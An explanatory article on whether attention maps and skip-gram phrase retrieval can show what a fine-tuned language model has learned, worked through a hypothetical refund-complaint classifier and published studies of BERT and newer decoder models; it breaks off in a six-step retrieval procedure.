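# Attention patterns and skip-gram retrieval as checks on what a fine-tuned language model has learned

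## What do these checks look at, and what are they meant to find?

A language model is a program that represents text as numbers and uses them to predict words. People who need one for a special purpose usually start with a base model, which someone has already trained on a large amount of general text, and train it further on a narrower task or body of text. This further training is called fine-tuning.

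After fine-tuning a language model, people often inspect the result by eye. They may draw an attention map, a table of how much the model draws on each word in a text when processing the others. Or they may pick a term that matters for the task and list the phrases from a collection of texts that the model represents most like that term. Both checks are quick and produce readable results.

A hypothetical retailer fine-tunes a model to sort customers' messages under four labels: refund owed, late delivery, faulty goods and no complaint. The classifier does well on messages held out of training. But nearly every training message containing the word "refund" was labelled "refund owed". The classifier may have learned to recognise demands for money back, or it may merely associate the word with the label.

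A good score alone can't show what a model has learned. Mueller (2026) gives a toy example in *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, a lecture for a Boston University course. A classifier of film reviews correctly labels "The movie was great" positive and "I hated it" negative. But it only uses a list of keywords: "great", "good" and "love" give positive, "bad", "worst" and "hate" give negative, and anything else gives positive. It would also label "not great" positive, but the two easy test sentences don't reveal that error.

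Inspecting a model's internals is supposed to catch this sort of problem. *Interpretability*, another university lecture (Krishna and Kamath, 2026), describes three possible findings. The model may look at the right thing, which gives people grounds to trust it. It may look at the wrong thing, in which case they can redesign it. Or it may look at something nobody knew about, which they can learn from. The maker of the complaint classifier mainly wants to know whether it looks at the right thing or the wrong one.

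### What it would mean to have learned "refund"

"Refund" is a core term here, meaning that the fine-tuned model must handle it correctly to do its task. Having learned the word is best defined by how the model would respond to different uses of it. Defining learning by attention maps would assume that the maps show what the model has learned, which is in doubt.

| Kind of message | Example | Right label | Label if the word alone decides |
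|---|---|---|---|
| Correct use | "You promised a refund in March and it never came." | refund owed | refund owed |
| Same demand, other words | "I'm still waiting for my money back." | refund owed | some other label |
| Near miss | "How long do I have to ask for a refund if the shoes don't fit?" | no complaint | refund owed |
| Negation | "I don't want a refund, I want the parcel you owed me on Monday." | late delivery | refund owed |
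| Unrelated use | "The desk I bought with my tax refund has a broken leg." | faulty goods | refund owed |

A model that has learned the term gets all of these kinds right, over many examples of each. A keyword rule also gets the plain correct uses right, and if the held-out messages resemble the training messages, the maker may have tested almost nothing else. A cruder fault is reliance on a spurious token, a word that occurs with a label in the training data but isn't a reason for it, such as the name of an employee who happened to handle most of the refunds.

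The same examples help to define a semantic boundary, the line between the uses a model treats as cases of a term and those it does not. Fine-tuning can move that line. Suppose the base model distinguishes demands for money back from messages that are only furious, but the fine-tuned model treats both as cases of "refund" because furious customers in the training data usually wanted refunds. The boundary of "refund" has then drifted outward. It can also shrink, so that the model no longer treats "my money back" as a case of "refund". Some movement is the purpose of fine-tuning, since a retailer may well want "return" to relate more to parcels than to journeys. Drift is a fault only where the model has lost a distinction that the task needs.

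The base model has no label called "refund owed", so its maker can't directly see which cases it would put in that category. The usual way to compare the two models is therefore to check which texts each one represents similarly.

### Tokens, embeddings and layers

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the same word can be split differently depending on where it appears. Elhage and colleagues describe an example in a 2021 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research into the internal workings of language models. In the models they studied, the name "Ralph" was often one token with a space before it but two, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. The classifier may likewise receive "Refund" at the start of a message as different tokens from "refund" in the middle of one, so a person reading an attention map has to know which tokens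 to look at.

The model represents each token as an embedding, which is a list of numbers called a vector. In the original transformer, the design behind today's large language models, each vector had 512 numbers. Older systems gave each word one fixed vector, but a transformer revises the vector according to context. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), shows why this matters with the example of a chicken that "didn't cross the road because it was too tired". Here "it" means the chicken, but if "tired" is changed to "wide", "it" means the road. A fixed vector for "it" would be the same in both sentences.

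The revision happens in a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin. Each layer takes the vectors from the layer below and mixes into each some information from other positions. So the "refund" of the tax refund and the "refund" of an angry demand start from the same token vector but can end up with very different vectors. In the higher layers, the vector at the position of "refund" also represents more than that word. In a model that predicts the next word, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Many classifiers instead start from a BERT-type model, which learns by guessing a hidden word from the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

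To say how alike two embeddings are, people mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results), and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The result is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for a right angle and 1 for the same direction, with other angles falling in between. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have similarity 1 even though the second is twice as long, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have similarity 0. A term's neighbourhood is the set of words or phrases whose embeddings are nearest to its own. If "money back" is in the neighbourhood of "refund" before fine-tuning and "worst company ever" has replaced it afterwards, the maker has reason to investigate.

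### How an attention head computes its weights

The part of a layer that moves information between positions consists of attention heads, several of them working in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so gets three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. Jurafsky and Martin describe them as three roles. The query stands for the token whose vector the head is now updating, the key for a token to compare it with, and the value for what that token supplies to the sum. For position *i* the head computes

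$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The first expression gives a score for each pair of positions. The second, the softmax, turns the scores into shares between 0 and 1 that add up to 1; these are the attention weights. The third adds up the value vectors, each scaled by its weight. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, writes all this in one line, for all positions at once:

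$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls.

Suppose the text is "the refund", preceded by the start token that many models add to every text, and the head is updating the vector at "refund". The dot products of the query at "refund" with the keys of the start token, "the" and "refund" are 15.6, 0 and 5.52. Here $d_k = 64$, so the head divides each by $\sqrt{d_k} = 8$, which gives scores of 1.95, 0 and 0.69.

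| Token | Score | Exponential of score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 1.95 | 7.03 | 0.70 |
| "the" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| "refund" | 0.69 | 1.99 | 0.20 |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 10.02, gives the weights. The output is 0.70 times the start token's value vector, plus 0.10 times that of "the", plus 0.20 times that of "refund".

Even in this small example, the numbers are easy to misread. "The" has a score of zero but still gets a tenth of the attention, because the softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. The weights are also shares of a fixed total. Removing the start token raises the weight on "refund" from 0.20 to 0.67, though its score stays the same. A maker who compares maps from before and after fine-tuning could therefore see "refund" gain weight only because another token lost it. The start token carries no information about refunds,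 and its weight of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the output comes from it. The output also depends on the value vectors, and *Contribution Weights* (2026) argues that some of these cancel others.

An attention map is a table of one head's weights for one text, with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that supplies it. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer, so a model with 12 such layers produces 96 maps for every message. Anyone looking for a strong link to "refund" can search all 96. The maps don't show the feedforward network, the other main part of each layer, which further transforms the vector at each position after attention has mixed information across positions.

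Some researchers measure how fine-tuning changes attention as well as inspecting it by eye. *DeformAr* (2025), which studies models that pick out names in text, computes the cosine similarity between the pretrained and fine-tuned models' attention scores for each test sentence. It separately compares the learned matrices that produce queries, keys and values, which stay fixed once training ends. It calls these matrices "attention weights", but Jurafsky and Martin use that name for the shares $\alpha_{ij}$, which change with every text.

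### Three meanings of "skip-gram"

When the classifier's maker lists similar phrases instead, these are usually n-grams and skip-grams. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. "Skip-gram" has three meanings in this field.

In its oldest sense, a skip-gram is an ordered group of words that may have other words between them. The text "x y z" contains the two-word n-grams "x y" and "y z", and allowing a gap adds "x z" (*How to define co-occurrence in different domains of study?*, 2019). Models that skip words go back to the early 1990s. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* explains the motive: as an n-gram gets longer, the exact sequence is less likely to have occurred before, but a sequence with most of the same words is more likely to have occurred. In *A Closer Look at Skip-gram Modelling* (2006), Guthrie, Allison and colleagues tested the idea. They collected all the skip-grams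 in a training corpus, with one to four skips, and measured how many of the ordinary n-grams in new documents they covered.

For the complaint classifier, the skip-gram "refund … never arrived" matches both "the refund you promised in March never arrived" and "my refund has never arrived". The two sentences share no sequence of two or more consecutive words that includes "refund".

Gaps multiply the phrases quickly. For groups of three words with at most *k* skipped words in all, from a text of *L* words, Guthrie and colleagues gave the count as

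$$\frac{(k+1)(k+2)}{6}(3L - 2k - 6)$$

and Krasnoshtan (2019), in *On the number of k-skip-n-grams*, later proved a formula for groups of any size. A text of 1,000 words has 998 ordinary three-word runs. With up to four skips it has 14,930 groups, most of which no one would recognise as a phrase.

"Skip-gram" is also the name of a training method in word2vec, a family of techniques for making word vectors. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained a simple network to take one word and predict the words around it, before and after. A follow-up, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), defines the quantity that training maximises, which amounts to

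$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{0 < |d| \le c} \log P(w_{i+d} \mid w_i)$$

The skip-gram objective is the sum of the log probabilities that the network gives to each neighbour up to *c* places away, averaged over the *N* words in the training text. Like gapped phrases, it involves words at a distance, but training produces one fixed vector for each word in the vocabulary rather than a list of phrases. People do confuse the two meanings of "skip-gram". For example, Krasnoshtan's paper is about counting gapped phrases, but it introduces the skip-gram as an efficient way of learning vector representations.

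Lastly, researchers who study the internals of models use "skip-gram" for a pattern that an attention head responds to. The 2021 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes "skip-trigrams", which consist of an earlier token, the current token and a next token that the first two make more or less likely. For instance, when "keep" appears earlier and "in" is the current token, a head can make "mind" more likely. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, write such rules for whole classes of words, for example "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". A skip-gram in this sense describes how the model works, whereas a gapped phrase is a feature of a text and exists independently of the model.

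Skip-gram retrieval checks a fine-tuned model by using it to embed a corpus's n-grams and skip-grams (phrases with gaps), then listing those nearest to a chosen term. The name covers a family of practices rather than one standard algorithm. These can differ in how many skips they allow, which layer the embeddings come from, how they combine several tokens into one vector, and how they measure nearness, and each choice can change the list. The check does not require word2vec, since the embeddings come from the fine-tuned model itself.

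### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the maker now finds a head with a heavy weight on "refund", and a neat list of phrases about money in the word's neighbourhood. Most people would feel reassured because the explanation is plausible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and distinguishes it from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other.

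Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference between a useful explanation and a faithful one with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers. Yet the explanations are wholly unfaithful, because the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case is an unfaithful explanation that is also convincing, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

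They conclude that people should not judge faithfulness by eye. Anyone who could see whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also object to scoring explanations against the words a human would have picked, since an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too. If the classifier puts the broken desk under "refund owed", a faithful explanation would highlight whatever caused the mistake, perhaps the word "refund", even though highlighting "broken leg" would look more sensible.

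This result weakens the case for checks that rely on inspection alone. A strange attention map or neighbour can still give a reason to test something, but a sensible one is weak evidence that the model has learned the right thing. Mikolov and colleagues made a related complaint about word vectors in 2013. They noted that earlier papers typically printed a table of words with their nearest neighbours and judged it intuitively, although it is easy to show that "France" is close to "Italy". They instead wrote 19,544 questions of the type "what is to *small* as *biggest* is to *big*?". In one comparison, their skip-gram vectors correctly answered 55 per cent of the questions about meaning and 59 per cent of those about grammar, under strict marking that counted synonyms as errors. A table of neighbours would have given little indication of how accurate the vectors were.

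How to measure faithfulness is less clear than how not to. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions, none of which they fully endorse:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations that vary wildly between near-identical messages then fail.
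- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Only on this assumption can a map of highlighted words be faithful at all, and it invites an obvious test, which is to delete the highlighted words and see whether the decision changes.

The message "I don't want a refund" already strains the last of these, because what "refund" contributes there depends on "don't".

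Tests of this kind can refute a method's faithfulness more easily than they can confirm it, because one counterexample is enough to show that the method is not faithful everywhere. Any explanation simplifies, so testers will nearly always find a counterexample. Researchers have disputed whether attention weights pass such tests since 2019. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) still lists some interpretability among the advantages of attention, because the weights show which positions the model treats as relevant. More generally, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the substitute measures rest on different assumptions and give results that vary with the task and the model.

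Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful, yes or no. An attention map might reflect the classifier's computation well enough on one-line refund demands but badly on long messages with a negation in the middle, so the maker would need to know which kind of message they were looking at.

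## How does attention change when a model is fine-tuned, and can it show which terms were learned?

The usual check for learning compares the attention maps of the base and fine-tuned models on the same texts. A heavy attention weight on "refund" in the fine-tuned complaint classifier is not enough evidence, because the base model may have given the word just as much. Even if the weight has risen, the weights on other nouns may have risen too.

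### How to compare two models' attention

The classifier's maker starts with messages from outside the training data, including awkward ones such as the one about the desk bought with a tax refund. The maker runs each message through both models and saves every head's attention map. Fine-tuning normally leaves the tokens and the number of heads unchanged, so each map has a counterpart of the same size in the other model.

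In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) measured how much fine-tuning changed each attention head. They flattened each head's attention map into a vector, computed the cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned versions, and averaged the similarities over up to 1,000 texts. A similarity of 1 means the head's attention is unchanged. *DeformAr* applies the same procedure to an English and an Arabic BERT model.

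Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) use in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. For row *i* of a map it is

$$D_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{\text{base}} \log \frac{\alpha_{ij}^{\text{base}}}{\alpha_{ij}^{\text{tuned}}}$$

This measure is 0 if the row has not changed, and it becomes large when a token that used to get much of the attention now gets very little. Averaging it over rows and texts gives one number per head.

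Measures that compare whole attention maps are poor at detecting a change in one word. In the earlier example of "the refund", a head gave 0.70 to the start token, 0.10 to "the" and 0.20 to "refund". If fine-tuning changes these weights to 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, the weight on "refund" rises by half, but the cosine similarity of the two rows is still 0.98 because the start token dominates both. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a similar problem with activations, the vectors inside a model. Their cosine similarity before and after fine-tuning stayed very high, but a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits such vectors into separate features, showed that the features had changed significantly.

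To follow one term, the maker needs the weights in its column of the map. Kovaleva and colleagues added up this column for each head and divided by the length of the text:

$$r(t) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \alpha_{it}$$

Here *t* is the term's position and *L* is the number of tokens. If the model splits a word into pieces, the maker can add up the attention weights going to the pieces and average the weights coming from them, as in *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019).

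Some heads give most of their attention to an attention sink, a token that attracts attention regardless of its meaning. In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) exclude the sink and calculate each word's share of the remaining attention. In the example, where the start token is the sink, attention to "refund" rises from 0.20 to 0.30, but its share of the remaining attention rises only from 0.67 to 0.75. The increase therefore came largely from the start token losing attention.

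The maker then repeats the measurement for control words, which should resemble "refund" in frequency, grammar and position but have no connection with the labels. "Weekend" might be suitable. If "weekend" gains as much attention as "refund", the change is not specific to "refund".

The training needs a control too. In *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) fine-tuned BERT to predict the brain activity of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Afterwards, one special token attended less to another in layers 8 and 9. They couldn't tell whether the brain recordings had caused this or whether fine-tuning on any task would have. The retailer could check for this in its own model by fine-tuning a second copy of the base model on the same messages with irrelevant labels, such as the weekday each message arrived. If "refund" gains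 attention in that copy as well, the complaint labels are probably not the reason.

### What changed in BERT

In the best-known early comparison, Kovaleva and colleagues took a BERT model with 144 attention heads (12 layers of 12) and fine-tuned it separately on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. One task was to judge whether a film review was positive. The others were to compare two texts, for example to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing or whether one followed from the other.

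BERT adds special tokens to its input. A classification token comes first, and the classifier uses its final vector to choose a label. A separator token marks the end of each sentence or passage. These tokens matter because much of the attention goes to them. On inspecting the maps, Kovaleva and colleagues found five recurring types:

- Vertical maps have strong columns, mostly at the special tokens.
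- In diagonal maps, each token gives most of its attention to the token before or after it.
- Some maps combine a vertical and a diagonal pattern.
- Block maps keep attention within each of the two sentences.
- Heterogeneous maps have no fixed shape and vary with the text.

They labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained an image classifier to sort the rest. It scored 0.86 out of 1 on the labelled maps. The heterogeneous type, which they thought most likely to contain interpretable linguistic information, made up between 32 and 61 per cent of maps, depending on the task. They called this an upper bound on the informative share, because an irregular map may not mean anything. On the task with the lowest share, about two thirds of the maps showed little beyond attention to neighbouring positions, sentence boundaries and special tokens.

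Fine-tuning changed the attention maps in the last two layers most on every task except recognising duplicate questions from the website Quora. Scores rose by an average of 35.9 points. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that the last two layers encode task-specific features responsible for the improvement, while earlier layers capture more basic information. They had some evidence that pretraining helped, because models given the same fine-tuning from random weights did worse on every task. The role of the last two layers is less certain, because the maps and the scores changing during the same training isn't enough to show that one change caused the other.

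Kovaleva and colleagues measured how much attention nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words received. After fine-tuning, some heads gave more attention to nouns and direct objects on three of the tasks, and to negation words on a question-answering task, but these amounts were negligible compared with the attention given to special tokens. In the final layer, the classification token gave most of its attention to the separator on four of the seven tasks and to punctuation on the other three. If the complaint classifier behaves similarly, its classification token could give most of its final-layer attention to a full stop.

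### Heads that track meaning, and heads that matter

A head can also follow a meaningful relation that the model's performance doesn't depend on. Kovaleva and colleagues took 473 short sentences from FrameNet, a database in which people have marked the roles that words play in a situation, such as buyer, seller and goods. In the base model, 2 of the 144 heads tended to link words related in this way. For example, in "He was becoming agitated", both gave a high weight to "he" when processing "agitated". Their average top weights on these links were 0.201 and 0.209, above the 99th percentile of all heads.

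The researchers then disabled heads in the fine-tuned models by making each one spread its attention evenly, giving every token in a text of *L* tokens a weight of 1/*L*. Disabling either of the two heads didn't reduce accuracy on any task. The heads' attention maps therefore weren't evidence that BERT used the relation for these tasks, though someone who had seen only the maps would probably have thought they were.

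Disabling other heads had a larger effect. Every task had at least one head whose removal improved performance, by between 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points. Disabling the whole first layer improved performance on one entailment task, RTE, by 3.2 points, although RTE was the smallest dataset, so its scores are the most affected by chance.

The experiment also found a pair of heads that affected performance in two of the fine-tuned models. One model judged how similar two sentences were, and the other judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Kovaleva and colleagues looked at these heads' attention maps for random inputs and found high weights on words that occurred in both sentences. They inferred that the models relied on word-by-word comparison. This is better evidence of learning than a striking map alone, because disabling the heads had already shown that they mattered. The finding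 also suggests a weakness in the models, because sentences can share most of their words and still differ in meaning, as "I want a refund" and "I don't want a refund" do. The researchers found no similar interpretation for the important heads in the other tasks.

### Grammar in the base model

Some of what looks like task learning exists before fine-tuning. Clark and colleagues studied a BERT model that had only been pretrained, testing whether each attention head picked out grammatical relations. For a given word, they took the other word the head attended to most as its prediction. They compared these predictions with grammatical annotations of *Wall Street Journal* text and with a baseline that always chose the word a fixed distance away.

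| Relation | Example of a linked pair | Best head, % correct | Fixed distance, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object and verb | "refund" and "want" | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Determiner and noun | "the" and "refund" | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Preposition and its object | "for" and "refund" | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and verb | "I" and "want" | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun | "tax" and "refund" | 70.4 | 70.2 |
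| Verb and particle | "sent" and "back" | 99.1 | 91.4 |

The examples are from the complaint setting, but the scores are those of Clark and colleagues. They are most informative when compared with a baseline. One head links particles to verbs correctly 99 per cent of the time, but simply choosing the previous word is right 91 per cent of the time. The direct-object head's score is much harder to explain by such a simple rule. No single head did well across all grammatical links. The best got 34.5 per cent right, against 26.3 per cent for the baseline.

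Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing, such as a pronoun and the name before it. It chose a correct earlier mention 65 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a rule that matched the main words of the two mentions and 69 per cent for a more elaborate rule-based system.

Strong attention from "refund" to "want" in the complaint classifier is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning taught the model about demands. A base BERT model would probably show the same link, since "refund" is the object of "want". The link is relevant only if fine-tuning changed it, and even then the change may have nothing to do with the label.

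### A tool for comparing the two models

DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020), in *Attention Flows*, built a program for visually comparing attention in base and fine-tuned models. It starts from the classification token in BERT's last layer and finds the tokens it attends to with a weight above a threshold in any head. It then does the same for each of those tokens in the layer before, and so on back through the model. The program draws the layers as rings and colours each link by whether it appears only in the base model, only in the fine-tuned model, or in both.

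The examples look sensible. A model fine-tuned to spot paraphrases attended to phrases that distinguished two sentences, such as "claims were preposterous" and "address the court", while the base model didn't. In a question-answering task, fine-tuning connected question words such as "what" to the answer "more than 50%". In an entailment task, the base model attended mostly to nouns, while the fine-tuned model attended more to verbs and prepositions that expressed relations between the nouns.

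This does not necessarily contradict the finding that attention to such words was negligible, because the two analyses count different things. Kovaleva and colleagues averaged weights over many texts, whereas Attention Flows draws a link if at least one of a layer's 12 heads passes a threshold that the user can adjust. A small but consistent change could appear in both analyses, but so could a link that occurs in only one text. DeRose and colleagues acknowledge that the tool compares only one sample at a time and cannot summarise a whole collection. It also shows only the model's attention.

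Three language-processing researchers and seven people recruited online tried the display. All seven online recruits thought the fine-tuned model attended better to task-relevant details, and one called the base model "gibberish-ish all the way". This is evidence that people find the display convincing, but the study didn't test whether the links they noticed had affected the model's decisions.

### Narrow attention as a warning sign

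The measures so far concern how much attention a term receives. Its row in the map holds the opposite information, namely where the model gets the material for the term's next vector. Attention entropy measures how widely that row spreads its weights:

$$H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij}$$

Suppose a message has four tokens. If the attention row for "refund" gives each token 0.25, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39 with natural logarithms. If it gives 0.97 to "refund" itself and 0.01 to each of the others, the entropy is 0.17. In the second case, the head adds almost no context to "refund", so it does little to distinguish a demanded refund from a tax refund.

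*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) used low attention entropy to look for words on which hate-speech classifiers had overfitted, meaning the classifiers had learned a link between word and label that doesn't hold in general. Such classifiers often label harmless posts as hateful because the posts mention a group. In one of the paper's examples, BERT classified a friendly message as hateful because of the word "Girl".

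The researchers fine-tuned BERT on three collections of social media posts, ran the training posts through the resulting models again, and averaged each word's entropy over all its occurrences. To reduce noise, they left out words that appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of posts. The ten words with the lowest averages in each collection included many slurs, but also "girls", "shut", "stupid", "trying" and "okay", and in Italian the word for "beautiful". These words occurred in an average of 4.7 per cent of posts, compared with 32.5 per cent for the most frequent terms, so they weren't simply the most common words. Many were strongly associated with one label; 96 per cent of the uses of "shut", for example, were in hateful posts.

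Attanasio and colleagues also trained models to avoid narrow attention. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \lambda \sum_{\ell} H^{\ell}$$

The first part is the ordinary classification error, $H^{\ell}$ is the average entropy in layer $\ell$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards broad attention. This method doesn't require a list of sensitive words.

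The bias test used artificial sentences that put many group names into the same hateful and harmless templates, such as "I hate all …" and "I love all …". The first result column below covers sentences about one group at a time. It gives the chance, in per cent, that the model ranks a hateful sentence above a harmless one, so random guessing would give 50. The other columns give F1, a measure of classification quality, weighted by class size.

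| Posts used for training | Ranking within groups | F1 on templates | F1 on real posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | 71.0 → 80.1 | 58.2 → 62.6 | 69.6 → 70.9 |
| Misogyny, Italian | 47.3 → 48.6 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 81.6 → 83.3 |
| Hate against various groups, English | 69.4 → 74.3 | 50.2 → 40.1 | 64.7 → 83.1 |

The English misogyny results are good. In Italian, the model still did no better than guessing on the templates. In the third collection, one measure of performance on templates got considerably worse while the others improved. So broader attention often helped, but it doesn't reliably remove bias.

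The improvements also don't prove that the listed words caused the errors, because the added term broadens attention for every token, including words that nobody suspected. A direct test would replace one listed word at a time and see whether the label changed. A word might also have low entropy because the model had correctly learned that it usually signals abuse, or because the base model already gave it narrow attention. The list came from the fine-tuned models alone, so it can't show what fine-tuning added.

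The formula also makes unequal weights much more even, because Attanasio and colleagues apply a second softmax after averaging the weights over all heads. In the four-token example, 0.97 and three times 0.01 become about 0.47 and three times 0.18, and the entropy rises from 0.17 to 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39. The effect is stronger in longer texts. A token that puts all its attention on one of 20 tokens gets an entropy of 2.95, while perfectly even attention over 19 tokens gives 2.94. Adding one token to the text can therefore change the entropy more than going from the narrowest to the broadest attention. Since the formula doesn't correct for length, words could end up on the list just because they come from short posts. The retailer can avoid this by comparing "refund" only with control words in the same messages.

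Attanasio and colleagues warn that their lists are neither complete nor absolute, and recommend them as a starting point for debugging. That seems right, because if "refund" or an employee's name ranked highest, the model's maker would know what to test first.

### Do the BERT findings hold in newer models?

Most recent work studies decoder models, which predict the next word. The rule that attention changes most in the last two layers doesn't always carry over to them.

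Li and colleagues compared four decoder models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, before and after fine-tuning on sentiment, question answering and translation. The layers where attention changed most varied by model and task. The size of the change also varied, with an average divergence of roughly 7 to 10 in the layers of Llama-3.2-1B but below about 1 in the larger Llama-2-7B. By contrast, the vectors that pass between layers changed most in about the last tenth of the model, so attention and the vectors it helps to produce can change in different layers.

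They also tested the assumption that the parts of a model that change most are the ones that matter. For each connection between parts of the model, they estimated how much the output would change if that connection carried information from a damaged text, such as a review with its sentiment words masked. To check the estimates, they replaced the signals on the 400 highest-ranked connections. Performance fell by 79 to 86 per cent, compared with 44 to 67 per cent for 400 random connections. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which often weren't the layers whose attention had changed most. This counts against Kovaleva and colleagues' explanation of BERT's last two layers, though it doesn't refute it for BERT itself.

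Two smaller studies also found changes outside the final layers. *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* (2025) reports that training heads to attend to the correct labels in a prompt changed the middle layers of Llama3 8B but had little effect on the early and late ones. Mishra (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to summarise news and found that attention entropy fell in 62 per cent of heads. The paper places the greatest changes in layers 2, 3 and 5 in one passage and in layers 5 to 8 in another, so it is weak evidence about where they occur. Summaries improved as entropy fell, which suggests that narrower attention isn't always a fault.

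Perlman and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence about how fine-tuning changes attention to different kinds of words. They studied RankLLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model that scores how well a document answers a search query. Its makers had fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. After fine-tuning, document tokens attended more to the query in layers 8 to 22, and attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell in later layers. Attention between identical words mostly decreased, in contrast to the repeated-word heads in BERT. However, this measure also counted tokens attending to themselves, and it couldn't detect matches between synonyms.

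The researchers undid the fine-tuning of attention in some layers and kept it in others to see where the changes mattered. The fully fine-tuned model scored 0.911 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, and the base model scored 0.199. Keeping the attention updates only in layers 10 to 18 recovered more than half of that gain, and undoing them in those layers lowered the score the most. Every version kept the fine-tuned feedforward networks, so some of the recovered gain may come from them.

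Groups of layers that gained more attention to rare words also tended to contribute more to ranking, with a correlation of 0.92. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups were overlapping windows of six layers and neighbouring windows shared five of them. "Rare" also covered every word except roughly the 180 most common, so "refund" and "weekend" would both count. The result supports a general shift towards informative words in the layers that contribute more to ranking, but it can't identify the particular terms that the model learned. Perlman and colleagues describe their account as correlational.

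Other studies report the same kind of shift on a smaller scale. In *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025), about 100 steps of fine-tuning moved the last token's attention in Llama-3.2-1B from the instructions in the prompt to "man", "driving" and "car" in the sentence "a man is driving a car". With much longer training, attention spread out again and the embeddings got worse. A developer who inspected only the final model could miss that the useful pattern had appeared earlier in training and then faded.

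*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) comes closer to a controlled comparison. Fine-tuning Mistral 7B to respect preferences that users had stated earlier in a conversation increased the model's attention to those statements by up to 4.97 per cent across 100 new examples, while attention to other parts of the conversation stayed largely the same. The model also became better at following preferences, but the comparison doesn't show whether the additional attention caused the improvement.

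Finally, the choice of test texts can determine whether a change is visible. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the activations of Gemma-2-9B with those of a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The activations were similar at every depth on ordinary web text, but differed in the later layers on instructions. The study didn't measure attention, but it makes sense to choose test texts with the same care when comparing attention. A retailer who compares the two complaint models on news articles may find almost no difference, so customers' messages are a better test.

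## How are the phrases that a model treats as similar retrieved?

Attention maps don't show which phrases a model ends up representing alike, but skip-gram retrieval can list them. To run it for "refund", the complaint classifier's maker takes six steps:

1. Choose a reference corpus, such as 100,000 customer messages from outside the training data.
2. List its n-grams and skip-grams, up to some length and some number of skipped words.
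3. Drop the phrases that occur only a few times.
4. Embed "refund" and every remaining phrase with the model.
5. Rank the phrases by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and that of "refund".
6. Read the top results in the sentences they came from.

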